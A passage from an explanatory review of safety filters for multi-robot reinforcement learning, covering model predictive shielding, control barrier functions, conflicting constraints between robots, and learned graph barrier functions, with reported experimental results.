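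2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy until the robots are stable or a time limit runs out.
3. If the simulated robots became stable without a collision, it executes the learned action. Otherwise, it executes the backup action.

The time limit was 120 steps of 0.025 seconds, or 3 seconds. That is exactly long enough to stop from the top speed of 3 units per second when braking at 1 unit per second squared.

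For example, if the car approaching a wall keeps its speed at (5, 3), it still hits the wall in the simulated braking, so the shield makes it brake immediately.

We can prove by induction that this works forever. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the learned action passes the check, the next state is recoverable too. If it fails, the backup takes one step along a path already known to be safe and to end in a stable state. The rest of that path is still safe and ends in the same state, so the next state is again recoverable. Robots that start in a recoverable state therefore always stay in recoverable states, all of which are collision-free. This proof does not apply to a shield with a short lookahead and no backup.

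The induction holds for any backup policy, even a learned one. A bad backup fails the check more often, but the shield always simulates the backup before relying on it. The induction does require the simulation to match reality exactly.

### Choosing which robots must brake

The simplest extension to a team treats all the robots as one robot, so if any of them is in danger, they all brake. Zhang and colleagues wanted as many robots as possible to keep following their learned policies, but with N robots there are 2ᴺ ways to choose which ones brake, so they use a greedy search. The search starts with every robot following its learned policy and simulates the result. It then switches any robot that could not recover to the backup and simulates again, repeating until the whole team can recover. If the check fails without identifying another robot to switch, they all brake.

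In one example with three robots, the middle one is about to hit an obstacle. The search makes it brake, but the robot on the right would then run into it, so the search makes that robot brake too. The robot on the left carries on. For ten robots, the search needs at most 11 rounds, compared with 1,024 possible combinations of braking and non-braking robots. It may not find the smallest group of robots that need to brake.

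Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots trained with MADDPG, each with its own goal and a penalty for collisions. They ran 500 episodes for each combination of three or four robots and three or four obstacles. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot using only its learned policy avoided collisions in less than half of the episodes. With either shield, no robot collided in any episode.

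Robots reached their goals far more often with the greedy shield than with the shield that made them all brake, in many cases about ten times as often. With three robots, the greedy shield came close to the unshielded policy, even though unshielded robots could collide and still count as reaching their goals. With four, it fell well behind, probably because the robots got in each other's way more often and kept braking. Four is a small team, so this result raises concerns about using the shield in crowded spaces.

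### Central control and random motion

Brorholt and colleagues object that the shield does not scale because it is centralized, and that it assumes a deterministic environment. The first objection is only partly right, because the greedy search's work grows roughly with the cube of the number of robots, N, rather than exponentially. The search takes up to N + 1 rounds, and each round must check every pair of robots for collisions. But the shield still needs the state of every robot before any of them can act, which is hard to arrange for a large team.

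The second objection is more serious. If wind pushes a drone off its simulated path, the drone may no longer be able to stop in time, and the induction fails. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) addresses this for random disturbances whose distribution is known. Its backup controller plans a path with a "tube" around it, a region meant to contain the real path despite the disturbances. The method estimates the tube's size from sampled runs, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. It kept a pole balanced on a moving cart and steered a particle past random obstacles, but it does not solve the problem of central control for a team.

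### How the backup limits the learned policy

The shield can allow an action only if the backup controller can keep the system safe afterwards. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of a backup that can only keep a stationary robot stationary, with which the shield would never let any robot start moving.

Braking strength matters in the same way. A car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop if it brakes at b metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it needs 33 metres if b = 6 and 100 metres if b = 2. A shield whose backup controller brakes at b = 2 would intervene 100 metres before an obstacle, even if the car's brakes could stop it in 33.

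Braking is the best possible defence for the car approaching a wall, but it may be a poor choice in other situations. A shield with a braking backup would have to keep a robot out of any situation where it could avoid an obstacle only by swerving. An aeroplane would need a different backup, such as circling in empty airspace.

### Barrier functions

Model predictive shielding replaces the whole action, so a robot may jump from full speed to full braking. Barrier functions allow smaller corrections in continuous motion. A barrier function h measures a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall minus a required clearance, and is negative in every unsafe state. An action is allowed if

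dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the action changes h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate of up to αh, so it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never falls below 0.

To correct a learned action u_L, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

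minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over all actions u that the robot can perform and that satisfy the condition.

Suppose a robot can change its velocity instantly. It is 2 metres from a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away, so its margin is 1 metre. With α = 1 per second, it may approach the wall at up to 1 metre per second. If the learned policy proposes moving at 3 metres per second towards the wall and 2 metres per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. For many robots, the condition is linear in the action, so the filter can find the corrected action by solving a quadratic program, which is fast enough to do while the robot moves.

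Limited brakes make a suitable h and α harder to find. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop. If h is its distance from an obstacle and α is 1, the condition allows that speed until the obstacle is 20 metres away, by which point it is too late to avoid a crash. With α = 0.3, the car starts to brake at 67 metres, which is early enough but twice as far away as necessary. Könighofer and colleagues describe a related problem in filters that use only linear barrier functions, which are easy to compute but overly cautious.

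### When constraints conflict

In a team, each pair of robots has its own barrier condition, which depends on what both robots do. A common way to avoid central control is to make each robot in the pair responsible for half of the change the condition requires, but this can leave a robot with no allowed action.

Suppose three robots are driving in a line. Robot A is catching up with B, so B's half of their condition requires it to accelerate by at least 1 metre per second squared. Robot C, in front, is slowing down, so B's half of that condition requires it to brake by at least 1. If a is B's acceleration, it has to satisfy

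a ≥ 1 and −a ≥ 1.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but adding them gives 0 ≥ 2, so no acceleration satisfies both, however powerful B's motor is. A different division of responsibility might work, because A could brake harder or C could speed up.

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, turn this kind of calculation into an exact test. If some weighted sum of the conditions requires more than all the robots' motors can supply together, no safe joint action exists under those conditions, and the weights show which interactions cause the conflict. Sah and Keshavan also compute the division of responsibility that leaves the most constrained robot with the largest possible margin.

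In 320 paired simulations, this division reduced the share of steps without an allowed action from about 50% to 6.2%. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160 (15%). The test examines one moment at a time, so passing it does not guarantee that an allowed action will exist at the next step.

Training can also help. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes a policy that learns to avoid regions where the conditions may conflict, while a filter handles the remaining dangers.

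### Barrier functions with a braking backup

Xu and colleagues solve the problem of limited brakes by building the backup into the barrier function. Their filter simulates every car braking to a standstill along its route and records B, the smallest safety margin along the way. An action is allowed if

B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(current state),

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the smallest gap during braking is 4 metres and λ is 0.5, for example, one action may reduce it to 2 metres at most. With λ = 1, the filter makes the same check as model predictive shielding, but it looks for the nearest allowed action before it falls back on full braking.

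Braking always satisfies the condition, because it continues along the path the filter has just simulated. It also satisfies the conditions for all pairs of cars at once, so these conditions cannot conflict. As long as the cars start in a state from which braking is safe, every car always has an allowed action.

The filter can run separately in each car. The cars broadcast their states and routes once per step, so any two cars can calculate the same pair of braking paths. They divide the spare distance between those paths, giving a larger share to the car that is approaching the other. Each car may deviate from its braking path by no more than its share, whatever the other does. This rules out some safe joint actions, but the cars never have to exchange their intended actions.

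Xu and colleagues tested several filters on ten deliberately unsafe driving policies, with 16 cars on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. They ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute per run.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Switches to full braking per 1,000 car-steps | Cars reaching their goals per second | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 | – |
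| Five barrier filters that check one step at a time | 0.25 to 1.22 | – | 0.75 to 1.12 | 5 to 16 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12 ms |
| Braking-based barrier, separate filters | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 13 ms |
| Braking-based barrier, central filter | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 81 ms |

All five one-step filters let cars collide, and every collision followed a step in which the filter had no allowed action. Model predictive shielding got almost as many cars to their goals as the new filter did, but it forced cars to brake 20 times as often. The new filter's main benefit in this test was therefore fewer sudden interventions. With 20 or more cars, the central version exceeded the 100 milliseconds available per step, while the separate filters averaged 8 milliseconds with 50 cars.

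Training with the filter also made the policies safer without it. Xu and colleagues trained the unsafe policies further with the filter on and a penalty for each correction, and no collisions occurred during this training. When they then switched the filter off, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. The policies still need the filter to guarantee safety, but they did better than the agents in the earlier experiments, which were trained with a shield and often collided without it.

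The proof assumes an exact model of the cars, messages that arrive without delay, and a filter in every car. It also covers only the moments when the filter runs, which are 0.1 seconds apart. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres between runs.

### Learned barrier functions for large groups

Finding a barrier function by hand is difficult for robots with complicated dynamics, so some researchers train a neural network to represent one. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced a version for groups of robots, which treats each robot as a node in a graph and connects it to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. Because the network's input comes only from a robot's neighbourhood, the same network can be used for a group of any size.

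*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) improves this method. It trains one network as the barrier function and another as the control policy. Training labels a state unsafe if there is a collision, and safe if the current policy avoids collisions for a set number of steps, usually 32. The policy learns to imitate the solution of the quadratic program, which finds the safe action closest to that of a simple controller heading for the goal. During operation, the robots run only the policy network, which is fast but leaves its actions unchecked.

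The paper proves that a group of any number of robots can stay safe forever if it starts in a state where the function's value is at least 0 for all robots. The theorem requires that the function satisfy the barrier condition for every neighbourhood and that all such states be free of collisions. Zhang, So and colleagues do not prove that their trained network meets these requirements. They consider such a proof difficult and perhaps impossible, because verifying large neural networks takes too much computation.

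The evidence for the trained network is therefore a measured safety rate, the share of robots that avoid every collision during a run. After training with 8 robots, the rate was above 80% in tests with more than 1,000. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would collide. In less crowded tests with up to 128 obstacles, more than 98% of robots reached their goals without a collision, in groups of both 256 and 1,024. Six real drones exchanged positions 32 times without colliding, but 32 trials cannot rule out a collision in about one flight in ten.

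As expected, the robots were so cautious at α = 0.01 that fewer reached their goals, and more of them collided at α = 100. Results differed little for α between 0.1 and 10. Robots in dense groups also blocked each other and failed to reach their goals. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) still mentions deadlocks near obstacles as a known limitation of this controller.

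Later versions drop some of the method's requirements. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train the policy and the barrier function together, without a model of the robots' motion or a ready-made controller. In tests with three simulation engines, the policies were about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed about as well as policies that ignored safety.

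Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, train one policy for mixed groups of robots. Each robot's input includes how much it and its neighbours can change their velocities in each direction within a short time. After training with eight robots of four types, the policy had a safety rate of 98.9% with 128 robots, and 95.2% reached their goals safely. On average, about 1.4 robots per run were involved in a collision. When car-like robots appeared only in the tests, the average safety rate was about 86%. Their theorem is also conditional, and they leave a formal guarantee for the learned policy to future work.
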